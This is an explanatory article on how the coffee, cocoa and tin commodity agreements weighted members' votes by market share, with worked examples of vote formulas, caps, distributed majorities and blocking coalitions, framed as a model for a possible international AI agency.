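# Voting by Market Share in the Coffee, Cocoa and Tin Agreements, and What It Suggests for an AI Agency

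## What is an international commodity agreement, and what did its members vote on?

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between countries that sell a raw material and countries that buy it, made to manage or study the market in that material. After the Second World War, governments signed such treaties for wheat, sugar, olive oil, tin, coffee and cocoa. Every member of the coffee, cocoa and tin agreements sat on a governing council, where its number of votes depended mainly on its share of the market. The coffee and cocoa agreements divide their parties into exporting and importing members, which the tin agreements call producing and consuming members.

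Such a treaty differs from a cartel because buyers are also members. *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a US Bureau of Mines circular by Witzig, defines a cartel as an agreement among producers only, who use it to divide markets, fix prices and keep competitors out. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, mostly leaves out OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, because its members are all producing countries.

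Coffee-importing countries joined a scheme to hold up the price of coffee partly because the exporters needed their help and were prepared to give them a say in return. In 1959 coffee producers made a short-term agreement among themselves. Bilder, who served on the US delegation that negotiated the agreement's successor, writes in *The International Coffee Agreement* that the producers set their export limits too high and that some of them exceeded even those. The limits were hard to enforce, partly because importing countries were not members. Under the 1962 agreement, each member's shipments had to carry a certificate of origin stating which country produced the coffee, and importing members promised to turn away other members' coffee that came without one. The United States also had a political motive, because its government had come to see a link between coffee prices, the stability of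 Latin American and African countries, and the amount of aid those countries would need.

### Unstable prices and dependence on one export

A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear, and then bears for another twenty-five to forty. Most of a grower's costs are for land and planting, so once the trees are planted he will generally pick the crop whatever the price. Coffee drinkers are also slow to respond to price changes. In Bilder's account, this slow adjustment led to oversupply after 1945. Strong demand and a run of frosts in Brazil drove prices up, so farmers planted heavily, especially in Central Africa, and by 1955 the new trees had raised exportable production above demand. Wholesale coffee averaged about 79 cents a pound in 1954 and sold for under 35 cents by 1962.

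Witzig gives estimates of the short-run elasticities for tin: when the price rises by 1 per cent, producers supply 0.42 per cent more and buyers use between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent less. When supply suddenly falls short, the price rises until extra production and reduced use together close the gap. A 5 per cent shortfall therefore raises the price by roughly 5 ÷ (0.42 + 0.1), or nearly 10 per cent, if demand responds least, and by 5 ÷ (0.42 + 0.5), or a little over 5 per cent, if it responds most. Actual gaps between production and consumption were often much larger, and were within 5 per cent in only a third of the years from 1910 to 1978.

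Price swings like these matter more to countries that have little else to sell. In 1961 coffee brought in about 60 per cent of Guatemala's export earnings and 59 per cent of El Salvador's, and Bilder estimates that a one-cent fall in the price cost Latin America about $45 million a year. Bolivia earned almost half its export income from tin. Foli (2015) reports in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* that more than twenty million people work in coffee, nearly all of which is grown in developing countries.

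Governments disagreed, though, about whether the aim was steadier prices or higher ones. The Second Tin Agreement used wording that producing and consuming countries could both sign, prices "fair to consumers" with "a reasonable return to producers". The U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Commodity Agreements* (1975), a report for a Senate subcommittee, describes the treaties as attempts both to raise prices and to stabilise them. It cites an official estimate that the coffee agreement transferred an average of $314 million a year from the United States to producing countries between 1964 and 1967. That figure depends on a guess about what coffee would have cost without the agreement, which the commissioners admit is hard to specify. But some transfer was plausible, and it gave both sides a reason to care how the votes were divided.

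### Export quotas and buffer stocks

An export quota is the quantity a member may export in a period under the agreement. Take the coffee market as it stood in 1962–63, when exporting countries had about 53 million bags to sell and importers wanted about 46 million. Left alone, the other 7 million bags drag the price down. Suppose instead that the council limits total exports to 46 million bags and gives one country a tenth of them. That country may ship 4.6 million bags, and if it has 5.3 million it must store or destroy the remaining 700,000. (Brazil, acting alone, destroyed some 78 million bags between 1931 and 1944.)

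The same example shows the weaknesses. Each exporter would like the others to limit their sales while it sells everything, and a country outside the agreement can legally sell everything. Quota shares also tend to protect inefficient producers at the expense of efficient ones. The U.S. International Trade Commission gives this objection considerable weight.

A buffer stock is a reserve of a commodity whose manager buys when the price is low and sells when it is high. Suppose a council sets a floor of $100 a tonne and a ceiling of $130. In a year of weak demand, mines produce 1,000 tonnes, but at $100 users want only 960. The manager buys the other 40 tonnes for $4,000, and the price stays at the floor. Later, users want 1,030 tonnes at $130, and mines still produce 1,000. The manager sells 30 tonnes for $3,900 and has 10 left. If the same shortage recurs the next year, he runs out and the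 price rises above the ceiling. A long glut instead leaves him with a warehouse full of metal and no money, which is roughly what happened to the tin stock in 1985.

The tin agreements used both a buffer stock and export quotas. When the price fell, the council could impose export quotas in addition to the buffer stock manager's purchases, but when it rose, the council had no other way to hold it down once the manager had sold all his tin. By Witzig's count, the price was below the floor for one month and above the ceiling for 49 months during the first four agreements.

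### The coffee, cocoa and tin agreements in order

| Commodity | Agreement | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1962 (in force from July 1963) and 1968 | Export quotas, until the early 1970s |
| Coffee | 1976 and 1983 | Export quotas, which the council could suspend; the last suspension came in 1989 |
| Coffee | 1994 and later | None; statistics and consultation |
| Cocoa | 1972 (in force from October 1973) and 1975 | Export quotas and a buffer stock |
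| Cocoa | 1980 and 1986 | Buffer stock, with a scheme for withholding cocoa from the market added in 1986 |
| Cocoa | 1993 and later | No quotas or buffer stock |
| Tin | First to Fifth (July 1956 to June 1982) | Buffer stock, with export quotas in reserve |
| Tin | Sixth (from July 1982) | Buffer stock, with export quotas in reserve |

The coffee quotas held prices within the agreed ranges for most of the 1960s. Then frosts in 1969 and 1971 cut the Brazilian crop and prices rose. After the dollar's devaluation in 1971, producers and consumers could not agree on how to adjust quotas and prices, and for a few years the coffee agreement survived only as a forum for statistics and negotiation. By late 1975 the managers of the first cocoa agreement had collected more than $55 million from a levy on exports but had no cocoa to sell, because the price had been above the ceiling since the agreement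 began. The tin agreements had the longest unbroken run, and export controls were in force for less than five of their first nineteen years. By the early 1990s *The Failure of International Commodity Agreements*, a law-review note, described such treaties as "nearly extinct".

### A thousand votes for each side

Tin producers had been making agreements since 1921. Under the 1937 to 1941 agreement, the United States and the United Kingdom, the main consumers, sent advisers who had no vote. The Americans complained that prices were too high and asked for a firm estimate of production costs, but nobody made one.

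After the war, buyers were offered votes rather than just advisers. The *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, the founding treaty of a trade body that never came into existence, has a chapter on commodity agreements. Article 62 allows agreements that control a market only where there is a burdensome surplus or widespread unemployment that normal market forces would not correct in time. Article 63 requires that, on matters of substance, countries mainly interested in importing the commodity together have as many votes as those mainly interested in exporting it.

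The rule did not depend on the charter, which never entered into force. In March 1947 the United Nations Economic and Social Council had already recommended an earlier draft of the chapter as a guide for its members. Bilder explains that coffee countries wanted the prestige, meeting rooms and secretariat of the United Nations for their 1962 conference, and to get them had to accept the draft's requirements, including an equal voice for exporters and importers.

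Exporters and importers had equal votes as groups, usually 1,000 each. An early post-war wheat agreement already used this arrangement, and the coffee, cocoa and tin agreements followed. Each group then divided its votes among its members. A commentary on the draft allowed for division according to the nature and extent of each country's interest, which in practice meant market share. In the Fifth Tin Agreement, 7 producing countries shared one set of 1,000 votes and 23 consuming countries shared the other. In 1979 Malaysia held 363 of the producers' votes and the United States held 257 of the consumers', while Ireland, which used hardly any tin, held 5.

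At the 1962 conference that drafted the coffee agreement, each country had one vote, so countries that traded little coffee had more voting power than they would have under the agreement itself. Bilder reports that these countries feared domination by the big exporters and importers and intended to make full use of their temporary power.

### Why market shares could carry votes

Most international bodies of the period gave each state one vote, and many governments regarded anything else as an insult to sovereign equality. Zamora says exceptions were made because it became clear that some organisations would not work without them. He quotes the political scientists Plano and Riggs, who say weighted voting is most common where the weights follow "a single measurable criterion" closely tied to the organisation's main job.

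Commodity councils fit that description well. In *Lit review of some international organisations*, a self-described rough note for the research organisation Forethought, rosehadshar (2026) says weighted votes suited these councils because their functions were narrow and because exports and imports made an easily defined basis for the weights. The note's history leans on a single source from 1980, so it adds little independent support, but the reasoning is sound. A tin council did little except manage tin, so a country's share of the tin trade was a fair first guess at how much it stood to gain or lose from a decision. The International Monetary Fund, by contrast, needed a formula with several factors to measure its members' economic strength. A narrow task also limits what a government gives up, since accepting 27 votes out of 1,000 on tin concedes nothing about its standing on anything else.

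Developing countries campaigned in the 1970s for more voting power at the IMF and the World Bank, but rosehadshar notes that some of them kept supporting weighted votes in commodity agreements. The equal split of votes between exporters and importers probably explains much of this. Coffee exporters were almost all developing countries, and they held half the votes however rich the importers were.

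### What came to a vote

The tin council fought hardest over the price range, the floor and ceiling that the buffer stock had to defend. From 1976 the United States opposed every proposed increase. In December of that year it was the only member to vote against raising the floor by 7.5 per cent and the ceiling by 12 per cent, and it lost. In January 1978 West Germany, Japan, Canada and Hungary joined it in rejecting another increase. On the 1979 figures, those five countries held 543 of the consumers' 1,000 votes. That was enough to block the increase, because a decision needed a distributed majority, meaning a majority of the producers' votes and a majority of the consumers' votes.

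Quotas were the next most important matter, and in coffee they were the most important. Bates and Lien point out in *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization* that the coffee organisation allocated the right to export by majority rule, whereas elsewhere the market does this. In tin, each quota lasted a calendar quarter, and the council could impose quotas only if it judged that the buffer stock alone would not defend the floor price. The stock also had to be likely to contain at least 5,000 tonnes when the quotas began. Changing that threshold required two-thirds of the votes on each side.

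The buffer stock manager handled day-to-day trading within limits. He had to sell when the price was above the ceiling and buy when it was below the floor. In the middle third of the range he could not trade without the council's permission, and the council could suspend his operations. Members also voted on the organisation's budget, the terms for admitting new countries, and whether to prolong an expiring treaty, as the tin council did in January 1981. Producers had to contribute to the tin stock in proportion to the percentages that determined their votes.

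Many decisions never reached a formal vote. In July 1978 the tin producers and the larger consumers privately agreed on a floor price of 1,350 Malaysian dollars per picul (about 60 kilograms) and a ceiling of 1,700. In exchange, the producers promised not to ask for higher prices for a year. Bolivia objected, but the council approved the new range without voting. The voting weights still mattered in such negotiations, because everyone could work out who would win a vote if the talks failed.

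## How was a market share turned into a number of votes?

When the US Senate Finance Committee backed a bill to carry out the 1962 coffee agreement, it argued that American interests were safe because the United States would hold at least 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes. Governments could make such forecasts because votes followed from trade statistics and a short formula. Every member received a few basic votes, the same number for all, and the members of each bloc divided the remaining proportional votes by market share:

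votes = b + (1,000 − n × b) × s

Here b is the number of basic votes per member, n is the number of members in the bloc, and s is the member's share of the bloc's trade. In a bloc of ten members with five basic votes each, the members split 50 votes equally and 950 in proportion to market share. A member with a fifth of the trade gets 5 + 950 × 0.2 = 195 votes.

The share s is a member's share of the members' total trade, not of world trade. Witzig labels the 1979 tin percentages as shares of world production and consumption, but they add up to 100 for the members alone, and China, which mined about 20,000 tonnes a year, was not a member. So when a large producer stays outside an agreement, each producer inside holds more votes than it would if the large producer joined.

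### The tin votes of 1979

The formula gives the votes that members of the Fifth Tin Agreement held in 1979. The seven producers had five basic votes each, which left 965 to share out in proportion to output. Malaysia mined 37.06 per cent of the producers' tin, so it was due 5 + 965 × 0.3706 = 362.6 votes, which was rounded to 363. The 23 consumers had 115 basic votes in total, which left 885 to share out in proportion to consumption. The United States used 28.42 per cent of the consumers' tin, so it was due 5 + 885 × 0.2842 = 256.5 votes, which was rounded to 257.

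| Member | Share of bloc (%) | Votes in strict proportion | Votes held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | | | |
| Malaysia | 37.06 | 370.6 | 363 |
| Bolivia | 19.04 | 190.4 | 189 |
| Thailand | 16.76 | 167.6 | 167 |
| Indonesia | 15.95 | 159.5 | 159 |
| Australia | 6.67 | 66.7 | 69 |
| Nigeria | 2.30 | 23.0 | 27 |
| Zaire | 2.22 | 22.2 | 26 |
| **Consumers** | | | |
| United States | 28.42 | 284.2 | 257 |
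| Japan | 18.12 | 181.2 | 165 |
| West Germany | 8.24 | 82.4 | 78 |
| United Kingdom | 7.64 | 76.4 | 73 |
| Soviet Union | 6.23 | 62.3 | 60 |
| France | 6.04 | 60.4 | 58 |
| Italy | 3.67 | 36.7 | 38 |
| Ireland | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fifteen others | 21.59 | 215.9 | 266 |

Before rounding, basic votes change a member's total by b × (1 − n × s), where b is the number of basic votes each member receives, n is the number of members in its group and s is its market share. Members with less than the average share, 1/n, gain votes, and those with more lose them. The average was 14.3 per cent among the seven producers, so Indonesia lost slightly and Australia gained. Among the 23 consumers it was 4.3 per cent, and Italy gained slightly.

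The same expression gives the number of votes the largest members lost. Compared with strict proportion, Malaysia lost about 8 votes and the United States nearly 28, although Malaysia had the bigger share of its bloc. The United States lost more because its bloc had more members (a larger n). Each extra member, however small, takes five votes out of the pool divided by market share, and most of that pool goes to the large members. The United States used more than 500 times as much tin as Ireland but had about 51 times as many votes.

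Basic votes also raised what small members paid toward the council's administrative budget. Under the United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982), a member paid one two-thousandth of that budget for each vote it held, so five basic votes cost a country 0.25 per cent, about ten times what Ireland would have paid on its consumption alone. Basic votes did not affect a member's buffer stock contribution, which depended only on the percentages.

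The Sixth Agreement does not allow fractional votes, and rounded numbers do not always add up to 1,000. Rounding each consumer's 1979 entitlement to the nearest whole number gives a total of 999. Italy was due 37.48 votes but held 38. Among the consumers whose entitlements would normally round down, Italy had the largest fraction, just ahead of Austria. This is consistent with the largest-remainder method, which gives leftover votes to the members with the largest fractions. Witzig does not name the method, and the published percentages are too coarse to confirm that Italy's fraction was larger than Austria's.

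### Five votes for an exporter with no exports

In a bloc with many small members, basic votes leave fewer votes to divide by market share. The International Coffee Council's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) gives 42 exporting members five basic votes each, or 210 in all, which leaves 790 of the bloc's 1,000 votes for market share. Brazil, with 40.53 per cent of the members' exports, gets 5 + 790 × 0.4053, or 325 votes.

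Gabon and Venezuela had average exports of zero over the four years in the calculation and still got five votes each. Liberia, which exported an average of 163 bags a year, or about ten tonnes, also got five. Seventeen exporters exported too little to earn a single proportional vote. Together they accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of exports and held 85 votes, while Vietnam, which exported some forty times as much coffee as all seventeen combined, held 89.

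Five votes in 1,000 will rarely decide anything, and a country with none would have little reason to join or to send in its statistics. But seventeen countries with five votes each have as many votes together as a major exporter, and the fixed allowance takes up more of the 1,000 votes with every country that joins. Some drafters guarded against this.

The Sixth Tin Agreement reduced the number of basic votes per consuming member if there were more than thirty such members. Each would then receive the highest whole number that kept the total of their basic votes within 150. The negotiating conference listed more than forty consuming countries, and if all of them had joined, each would have had three basic votes. The same limit would also give each of the 42 coffee exporters three basic votes, and Brazil would have 357 votes in total instead of 325.

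The 1975 cocoa agreement instead fixed the total number of votes to be shared equally. Its text, published in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1977), divides 100 votes equally among the exporting members and the other 900 by their basic quotas, the reference quantities used for export limits. Ten exporters would each get ten of the equally divided votes, and twenty would each get five. Because those votes stayed at a tenth of the exporters' total however many joined, large exporters never gave up more than that share.

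The International Cocoa Organization's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2023) gives each exporter five basic votes and divides the rest of the exporters' votes by market share. It divides all the importers' votes by market share, subject to a minimum of five each. A minimum takes fewer votes from large members than basic votes do, because only countries below it need extra votes. In a bloc of thirty importers, one with 0.3 per cent of the trade would get three of the bloc's 1,000 votes in strict proportion. The minimum raises this to five, whereas five basic votes plus a share of the rest would give it about eight. An importer with half the trade would have 430 votes under the basic-vote formula, but 500 with a minimum, less whatever it gave up to raise the smallest members to five.

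### Why the councils averaged several years

Harvests vary from year to year, and so would votes if the councils used only the latest figures. Suppose twenty coffee exporters together ship 100 million bags a year, and one of them ships 10 million. With five basic votes each, that country has 95 votes. Then a frost halves its exports for a year while the others ship their usual 90 million. Its share falls to 5.3 per cent and its votes to 52 if only that year is counted, but to 8.9 per cent and 85 votes if the council uses a four-year average.

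The drawback is that averages are slow to reflect lasting changes. If the same country instead doubles its exports permanently, its true share rises to about 18 per cent, but its first four-year average is only 12 per cent and takes another three years to reach 18. Averaging therefore favours established exporters over growing ones, whatever their size. Cocoa's three-year average does this a little less than coffee's four-year average.

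For tin consumers, the Sixth Agreement averaged the three preceding calendar years. For producers, under annex F of the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, the council started with four quarters of production, moved to the latest 24 months at the next yearly revision, and used 36 months from the third revision onwards. It had to leave out production in any period when export quotas were in force. This makes sense, since a mine's output under a quota depends partly on what the council has allowed. The council also could not revise the percentages until four consecutive quarters had passed without quotas, so a long run of quotas would have left the producers' shares unchanged.

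Annex F also prevented any producer's percentage from falling by more than a tenth of its starting level within twelve months. On the 1979 figures, Malaysia's 37.06 per cent could have dropped no lower than 33.35 per cent in a year, so it would have kept at least 327 of its 363 votes even if half its mines had closed. Since the percentages must add up to 100, limiting one member's losses also limits other members' gains. The council could waive or modify any of these rules in exceptional circumstances, such as a national disaster or a major strike, by a two-thirds majority of the votes on each side.

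### Recalculating when membership changes

All these councils revised their votes once a year, and again whenever a country joined or left. A change in membership alters both n and everyone's s, so a member's number of votes can change considerably even if its own trade stays the same.

When small members drop out, nearly all their basic votes go to the large ones, as happened in coffee in 2025/26. The International Coffee Council published a second distribution that left out fourteen exporters whose membership it had suspended over unpaid dues. Those fourteen had shipped 1.3 per cent of the coffee but held 79 votes, 70 of them basic. With 28 exporters left, the basic votes came to 140 and the proportional votes to 860. Brazil rose from 325 votes to 358, Colombia from 94 to 103 and Vietnam from 89 to 97, while Madagascar stayed at five.

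(The council also tidied up its rounding. The first distribution gave exporters only 998 votes, because each country's entitlement had been rounded separately. In the second, the two spare votes went to Cameroon and Costa Rica, which had the largest fractions among the countries due to be rounded down, as Italy apparently had in 1979.)

When large countries stay out of an agreement, the remaining members gain votes mostly because their shares rise. The conference that negotiated the Sixth Tin Agreement listed nine producing countries and put Malaysia at 35.15 per cent of their output, which would have given it 341 votes if all nine had joined. When the agreement came into force in July 1982, only Australia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had signed up as producers. Malaysia's share among those four was 44.5 per cent on the same figures, worth 441 votes. The council set its own percentages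 at its first session, so the actual number may have been different, but on this estimate Malaysia was only nine votes short of the most any member could hold.

### How a cap redistributes votes

The Sixth Tin Agreement capped each member at 450 votes. It did not specify what happened to votes above the cap, but each bloc had to hold 1,000 votes, so the excess could only go to the bloc's other members.

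In coffee, each member must hold less than two-thirds of its bloc's 1,000 votes, so the most it can have is 666. Among the seven importing members in 2025/26, the European Union, which votes as one member, accounts for 81.88 per cent of imports. Each of the seven gets five basic votes, and the remaining 965 are divided by import share. Without the cap, the EU would have 5 + 965 × 0.8188, or about 795 votes. The cap removes 129 of them.

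The other six importers share the 334 votes that remain after the EU receives 666 of the 1,000. Each gets five basic votes, for a total of 30, and they divide the other 304 in proportion to their coffee imports. Japan buys 5.60 per cent of the whole bloc's coffee but 30.9 per cent of the coffee that the six buy, so it gets 5 + 304 × 0.309, or 99 votes. Without the cap it would have had about 59.

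| Importing member | Share of imports (%) | Votes without the cap (approx.) | Votes with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 81.88 | 795 | 666 |
| Japan | 5.60 | 59 | 99 |
| Russian Federation | 4.66 | 50 | 83 |
| United Kingdom | 3.95 | 43 | 71 |
| Switzerland | 2.95 | 33 | 54 |
| Norway | 0.57 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunisia | 0.40 | 9 | 12 |

Basic votes help the smallest members most, while a cap mainly helps middle-sized ones, because the votes above the cap are redistributed in proportion to market share. Japan gains forty votes from the cap and Tunisia gains three. A lower cap redistributes more votes. Japan would have 166 votes with a cap of 450, the one used for tin, and 181 with a cap of 400.

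A low cap can produce odd results in a small bloc. The amended cocoa agreement limits each member to 400 votes but exempts the European Union and similar intergovernmental organisations. A list annexed to the text shows that in October 2021 the EU held 929 of the importers' 1,000 votes, Russia 47 and Switzerland 24. Without the exemption, the EU would have dropped to 400 votes, and the other 600 would have been split in proportion, with roughly 397 for Russia and 203 for Switzerland. Two countries with perhaps 7 per cent of the imports could then have outvoted the buyer of nearly all the rest. The drafters chose instead to let one member dominate the bloc. The coffee agreement's two-thirds limit is a compromise by comparison, since it takes away a sixth of the EU's votes but still leaves it with a majority of the bloc.

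The cocoa cap does limit votes on the exporting side. Côte d'Ivoire held exactly 400 votes in the same list, and Ghana came next with 202.

### The rules compared

| Agreement | Basic votes | Vote basis | Averaging period | Vote cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin, Sixth (1982) | 5 each; fewer for consumers if there are more than 30 | Production for producers, consumption for consumers | Producers: 12 months, then 24, then 36. Consumers: 3 calendar years | 450 |
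| Coffee, 2007 | 5 each | Volume of exports or imports | 4 calendar years | Below two-thirds (666) |
| Coffee, 2022 | 5 each | Half volume, half value of exports or imports | 4 calendar years | Below two-thirds (666) |
| Cocoa, 1975 | Exporters: 100 shared equally | Exporters: basic quotas | Exporters: none, since votes followed the quotas | 300 |
| Cocoa, 2010, as amended in 2022 | Exporters: 5 each. Importers: a minimum of 5 | Volume of exports or imports | 3 cocoa years (October to September) | 400, with the EU exempt |

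The coffee agreement adopted in 2022 changes how the council measures a member's share of trade but keeps the rest of the formula. According to the treaty text published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), half the proportional votes depend on a member's share of trade by volume and half on its share by value. An exporter with 10 per cent of the volume and 14 per cent of the value would count as having 12 per cent. The council was still using the 2007 rules for 2025/26.

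A large member does best with a high cap and either few basic votes or a limit on their total. The 2007 coffee rules give it only the high cap. Brazil is far below the cap of 666 votes, so it gains nothing from the cap being high, and it bears much of the loss from the 210 basic votes. The EU shares its bloc with only six other members and loses far more to the cap than to the basic votes. The 1975 cocoa rules combined a tight limit on equal votes with a low cap. The big exporters lost few votes to the very small ones, but any exporter due more than 300 votes lost the excess to its competitors.

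These limits apply only to a member's own votes. Both cocoa agreements let a country authorise another member of its bloc to vote for it, and the cap does not cover these proxy votes, as the 1975 text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR makes explicit. Côte d'Ivoire, which has 400 votes, could also cast Ghana's 202, giving it a majority of the exporters' votes to cast. But the current text would require it to cast Ghana's votes as Ghana directed.

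## What did it take to pass a decision when the two sides were counted separately?

Côte d'Ivoire could not pass a decision even with Ghana's votes, because the importers vote separately and must also agree. The coffee and tin councils likewise required this distributed majority for nearly every important decision.

### Distributed majorities and cocoa's special vote

A distributed majority can be simple or two-thirds. Under the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, a simple distributed majority requires more than half the votes cast on each side, and a two-thirds distributed majority requires at least two-thirds. Suppose producers vote 900 to 100 for a higher floor price, and consumers vote 510 to 490 against it. The proposal has 1,390 of the 2,000 votes, nearly 70 per cent, but it fails even under the simple rule because fewer than half the consumer votes support it.

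For its most important decisions the cocoa council used a "special vote", which also counted how many members were in favour. Under the Irish Treaty Series' *International Cocoa Agreement* (1980), a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast on each side and the support of at least half of the members present and voting. Suppose ten exporters and fifteen importers vote. Four large exporters with 800 votes and five large importers with 750 support a proposal, and everyone else opposes it. The proposal has two-thirds of the votes on each side, but it fails because only nine of the 25 members support it and it needs thirteen.

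The head count therefore gave small countries protection that their few votes could not. The current cocoa agreement has a weaker head-count rule. According to the text published by the International Cocoa Organization, at least five exporters and a majority of the importers must be present for a special vote, but they need not support the proposal.

### Abstaining and staying away

In all three commodities the majority was a share of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count as votes. In 1979 Malaysia held 363 of the tin producers' 1,000 votes. If it voted against a proposal that needed two-thirds, the other six producers' 637 votes were 30 short of the 667 needed. If it abstained, only those 637 votes could be cast, and 425 were enough. A government that disliked a proposal but did not want to be blamed for blocking it could therefore abstain and let it pass.

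An abstention by a large member also gave the remaining opponents more weight. When all seven producers voted, blocking a two-thirds decision took 334 votes. Bolivia had 189, so it needed Thailand or Indonesia to vote with it if Malaysia was in favour. When Malaysia abstained, 213 votes were enough to block, and Bolivia could reach that with Nigeria's 27.

Staying away had a different effect because each council needed a quorum, a minimum attendance, before it could decide anything. In the Sixth Tin Agreement, the quorum was two-thirds of the votes on each side. Malaysia, with 363 votes, could have stopped a session from opening by not turning up, but probably not for long, because the council would then call another meeting, at least seven days later, which needed only 500 votes on each side.

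The first tin agreement had a looser rule. Under the UK Treaty Series' *International Tin Agreement* (1954), the second meeting needed delegates with more than 1,000 votes in total, from either side. All the producers and one small consuming country could have met that requirement. Since only votes cast counted, that country's few votes would have made up the consumers' entire vote.

The 1983 coffee agreement, published in the Irish Treaty Series as *International Coffee Agreement* (1982), had a much stricter quorum. A majority of the members had to be present, and they had to hold two-thirds of the votes on each side. The chairman could postpone the opening by a few hours as often as he liked, but this did not lower the requirement. Members with more than a third of either side's votes could therefore prevent a meeting for as long as they stayed away.

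### Which decisions needed two-thirds

| Decision | Tin, Sixth (1982) | Coffee, 1983 | Cocoa, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything without its own rule | Simple distributed majority | Simple distributed majority | Simple distributed majority |
| Changing the price range | Simple distributed majority | Two-thirds distributed majority | Special vote |
| Imposing export quotas | Two-thirds or simple distributed majority, depending on the size of the buffer stock | Two-thirds distributed majority | No export quotas |
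| Borrowing for the buffer stock | Simple distributed majority | No buffer stock | Simple distributed majority |
| Appointing the head of the organisation | Two-thirds distributed majority | Simple distributed majority | Special vote |

The tin agreement made it easier to limit exports as the buffer stock filled up. Once the manager held 35,000 tonnes, out of a maximum of 50,000, the council could limit exports by a two-thirds distributed majority. Once he held 40,000, it needed only a simple distributed majority. With the stock nearly full, the manager could not buy much more tin to support the price, so there was a stronger case for cutting exports and for making it harder for a minority to block the cuts.

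Every quota decision under the 1983 coffee agreement needed two-thirds of the votes on each side. The 1962 agreement had an exception to protect consumers. Bilder reports that if prices moved sharply, the council could adjust quotas at any time by a simple majority, so that producers could not manipulate the market by keeping supplies short.

The cocoa council also excluded some countries from some votes. Exporters that grew only "fine or flavour" cocoa, the more expensive kind, did not pay the levy that financed the buffer stock and could not vote on how the council ran the stock.

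### Who could block a tin decision in 1979?

The vote table in Witzig is detailed enough to work out which countries could stop a decision. The figures below are for a vote in which every member took part.

| | Seven producers | 23 consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group able to block a two-thirds decision (334 votes) | Malaysia alone | The United States with Japan or West Germany |
| Smallest group able to block a simple decision (500 votes) | Malaysia with Bolivia, Thailand or Indonesia | The United States, Japan and West Germany |
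| Fewest members able to deliver a simple majority (501 votes) | 2 | 4 |
| Fewest members able to deliver two-thirds (667 votes) | 3 | 6 |

No consuming country could block a two-thirds decision alone, but the United States (257 votes) and West Germany (78) could do so together, with one vote more than the 334 needed. The United States and the United Kingdom had 330 together, so they would have needed a third country, though even Ireland's five votes would have been enough. Among the producers, Thailand and Indonesia together were eight votes short of a veto.

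The United States, Japan and West Germany together held exactly 500 of the consumers' votes, and a change in the price range needed more than 500. The three could block a change, because the other consumers had no more than 500 votes between them, but they needed a fourth country to pass one. In January 1978 they rejected a price increase along with Canada and Hungary, though on the 1979 figures their own votes would have been enough.

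When all seven producers voted, the votes of Australia, Nigeria and Zaire could never change the result of a simple majority vote. Together they held 122 votes. Adding those to Malaysia's 363 gives 485, which is short of a majority, and adding them to the votes of any two of Bolivia, Thailand and Indonesia gives even fewer. Malaysia already had a majority with any one of Bolivia, Thailand and Indonesia, and those three had a majority without Malaysia.

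Malaysia also had more influence than its share of the votes would suggest. If the four large producers joined the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order, Malaysia would supply the deciding votes whenever it came second or third, which is half the time. Bolivia, Thailand and Indonesia would each do so a sixth of the time, although Bolivia had 30 more votes than Indonesia.

### What if all 2,000 votes had gone into one pool?

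Under the first tin agreement, ordinary decisions needed a majority of all the votes cast, whichever side they came from, unless the treaty provided otherwise. If the council had used this rule for prices in 1979, the seven producers could have raised the floor price with only Ireland's support, by 1,005 votes to 995.

Pooling the votes would also have reversed the result of January 1978, when separate counting allowed five consuming countries to stop the increase. On the 1979 figures, those five held 543 votes, or 27 per cent of the total. Assuming all the producers and all the other consumers supported the increase, it would have had 1,457 votes, enough even for a two-thirds majority of the pool.

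A single pool would have been just as dangerous for the producers. If all the consumers had wanted a lower floor price, they would have needed only one producer to join them. The most likely one was Australia, the only producing member that used much tin itself. With its 69 votes, the consumers would have won by 1,069 to 931.

Even in 1954 the drafters required a distributed majority, rather than a pooled one, for decisions on prices and export limits. By the Sixth Agreement the distributed majority had become the default. A pooled majority was still enough to take back powers that the council had delegated to a committee, so a united side needed only one ally from the other side to do this.

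The separate count stopped either side from setting prices alone, and it would have done so even if the two blocs had held different numbers of votes. If producers had held 500 votes and consumers 1,500, a proposal would still have needed a majority of each, so either side could have blocked it. Equal totals matter when votes are pooled, and in the tin council they also meant that the two sides paid equal shares of the administrative budget.

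### Could one country hold up everyone else?

When delegates negotiated the 1962 coffee agreement, Brazil accounted for almost 40 per cent of exports and the United States for almost 52 per cent of imports. According to Bilder, one of the conference's main questions was whether the two countries should have a veto. A member needs only 334 votes to block a two-thirds decision, so a vote cap can prevent a single member's veto only if it is below that number. The caps of 400 votes in coffee and 450 in tin were too high. Of the caps described so far, only cocoa's old limit of 300 was low enough, and it prevented a veto only if few members abstained.

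The 1983 coffee agreement had another way to prevent a single member from blocking a decision. If a proposal missed the two-thirds it needed because three or fewer members on one side opposed it, the council could vote again within 48 hours. If two or fewer then blocked it, the council could vote a third time within another 24 hours. If only one member on one side blocked it in the third vote, the proposal passed.

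The opponent could not easily prevent the repeat votes. The council needed a simple distributed majority and a majority of the members present to hold one, and no member could have more than 400 votes, well below half of its side's total. To block a proposal for good, a large exporter therefore needed at least one other exporter, however small, to join it in voting against the proposal three times within about three days. This gave the other members time to put pressure on the smaller country.

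The 1980 cocoa agreement used much the same procedure. The voting rules of the Sixth Tin Agreement included no similar procedure, so a producer with more than a third of its side's votes had a real veto.

In the cocoa agreement, a single exporter can now have a veto. Every decision the council votes on requires a special vote, and Côte d'Ivoire could block any of them with the 400 votes it held in October 2021. A proposal that fails twice counts as rejected, even if only one country opposed it.

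### What happened when the council could not agree?

Giving each side a veto can cause deadlock, because either side can refuse a change that the other badly wants. The result then depends on what the treaty prescribes when there is no decision.

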